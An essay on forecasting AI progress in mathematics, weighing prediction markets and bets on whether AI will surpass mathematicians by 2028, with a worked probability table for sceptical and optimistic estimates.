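Some forecasters have expected too much. Around the start of 2026, Daniel Reeves, who runs the Fields medallist market, thought frontier models could already beat him at all of mathematics. In AGI Friday he gave a 67% chance that nobody would find a problem he could solve and the leading models could not. People had until 10 January to post one in the comments on Manifold's *Does AI Pareto-dominate technical but non-mathematician humans at math?*. On 7 February the market was still unresolved, but its price was only 28%, so traders had come to think Reeves was probably wrong.

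Reeves is not a professional mathematician, and the models were already much better than he was at most mathematics. But he asked whether they were at least as good as he was at all of it, and a single counterexample would make the answer no. Surpassing every specialist in every area is far more demanding than matching one amateur in all of them, which was itself doubtful.

Forecasters were slightly too optimistic about how many of Epoch AI's listed unsolved problems AI would solve. In Metaculus' *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems*, which asked for the total on 1 May 2026, they gave a probability of about 63% to one or fewer, 29% to two and 8% to more. The correct answer was one or fewer.

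Many claims about AI in early 2025 were also premature. Litt told Be Giant that people were dramatically overstating what the models could do when he made his bet, but that many of those claims had come true by August 2026. A forecast in March 2025 that AI would have those abilities within 18 months might therefore have been right.

Forecasters may now be overcorrecting. According to thezvi, in the week after the Riemann proof, real-money markets raised the probability that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. The markets' probability of a verified answer within 37 days was 16%. thezvi considers the jump an overreaction, though the earlier 5% was too low. It is too soon to say who is right, but one proof, even of the Riemann hypothesis, is weak evidence for a tenfold increase in the probability of solving a different problem.

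### From one success to every area

Most of the forecasts that came due were about a single achievement, such as a proof of one conjecture or a paper good enough for one journal. The forecasters mostly expected AI to take longer than it did. The same may not be true of forecasts about every area of mathematics, since they cover far more than a single achievement.

But uneven ability affects the two kinds of forecast differently. If AI is very good at some problems and poor at others, it will reach many individual milestones early, because each needs only one success. It will also take longer to surpass people in every area, because one failure is enough to prevent that. In the earlier example of 32 areas, AI surpasses people in the first area after about one month on average and in the last after about 35. A forecast based only on the typical area, at 18 months, would be far too late for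 the first and far too early for the last.

Litt's bet and Reeves's market both fit this pattern. Litt thought an *Annals*-quality paper would require broad ability, so he predicted too late a date for the first one. The models did so well on most of the problems Reeves tried that he expected broad ability too early.

Metaculus's forecasters, Manifold's traders, Tao and Litt were all surprised by the same Riemann proof. These were not four independent failures, because all four had seen the same public evidence and none knew what Alpöge was doing.

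The Riemann hypothesis deserves extra weight, though, because people had named it as a test years in advance. That makes it harder to argue that AI companies only announce the problems that suit their models, and it should make forecasters less confident that any particular famous problem is out of reach.

*Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* noted in 2025 that progress had at times exceeded almost all forecasters' reasonable expectations. This justifies predicting earlier dates for solving problems. It justifies a smaller change for developing definitions and theories, because far fewer forecasts about those have reached their target dates.

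Forecasters in Litt's market also have to predict his opinion. He conceded his bet with Besiroglu before AI had met its condition, which suggests that he will not use technicalities to avoid resolving the market as yes. But for the bet he had promised to favour Besiroglu in unclear cases, and the market's criteria include no similar promise.

### Multiplying the probabilities

For Litt's market to resolve yes, four things should normally happen by 17 July 2028. A forecaster can estimate the chance of each one, assuming that the ones before it have happened, and multiply the results. Here are two illustrative sets of estimates:

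| Condition | Sceptic | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| AI is better than most specialists at answering posed questions in every area | 70% | 90% |
| If so, it is also better at the remaining work, such as definitions and conjectures | 15% | 70% |
| If so, the public has such a system in time for mathematicians to test it | 70% | 85% |
| If so, Litt answers yes | 60% | 85% |
| All four | 4% | 46% |

Both forecasters are fairly confident about AI's ability to answer posed questions, because it has done well on First Proof and its October results cover many areas. The sceptic doubts that AI will be better at the rest of mathematicians' work by mid-2028, and can point out that Litt placed this milestone in 2029 or later even in a story that assumes superhuman AI. The optimist replies that AI has closed other gaps within months, and that Litt expects rapid progress to continue for another year. They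 also disagree somewhat about how long companies will hold back their best models and how much evidence Litt will want.

Most of the gap between the two forecasts comes from the estimates for the remaining work. If the sceptic adopts the optimist's 70% for it and changes nothing else, the sceptic's forecast rises from 4% to 21%. Adopting the optimist's other three numbers instead raises it only to 10%. A forecaster with limited time should therefore study whether AI can produce good definitions and conjectures, because another famous proof would mainly raise the estimate for posed questions, which is already high.

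Each estimate should assume that the earlier conditions are met. A company might normally release 85% of its new models in time but hesitate over one that surpasses mathematicians in every area, because the same ability could be dangerous in other fields. If the optimist lowers the chance of timely release to 60%, the overall probability falls from 46% to 32%.

Multiplying probabilities can also make a forecast too low, because it leaves out other ways to reach a yes. Litt might decide that AI outperforms most mathematicians even if it is still behind in a small area he knows little about. The sceptic's estimates imply an 89.5% chance that AI fails at least one of the first two conditions. If Litt still answered yes in 3% of those cases, that would add 2.7 percentage points and bring the sceptic's total to about 7%. For the optimist, the same allowance adds only about one point.

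The old market price falls between the two forecasters' estimates. Someone who gave timely release and a favourable verdict an 80% chance each would need to think AI had about a 47% chance of meeting both ability conditions to justify a price of 30%.

The claim that AI will surpass all human mathematicians by the end of 2028 needs a different calculation. The last two conditions drop out because the claim does not depend on public release or on Litt, and AI has five more months. But AI now has to beat the best specialist in each area, including the few mathematicians who build major theories. If the sceptic gives AI a 50% chance of doing this on posed questions and a 5% chance on the remaining work, the overall probability is 2.5%. If the optimist gives 80% and 50%, it is 40%. They disagree more about the remaining work, where their estimates differ by a factor of ten, than about posed questions,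 where they differ by a factor of 1.6.
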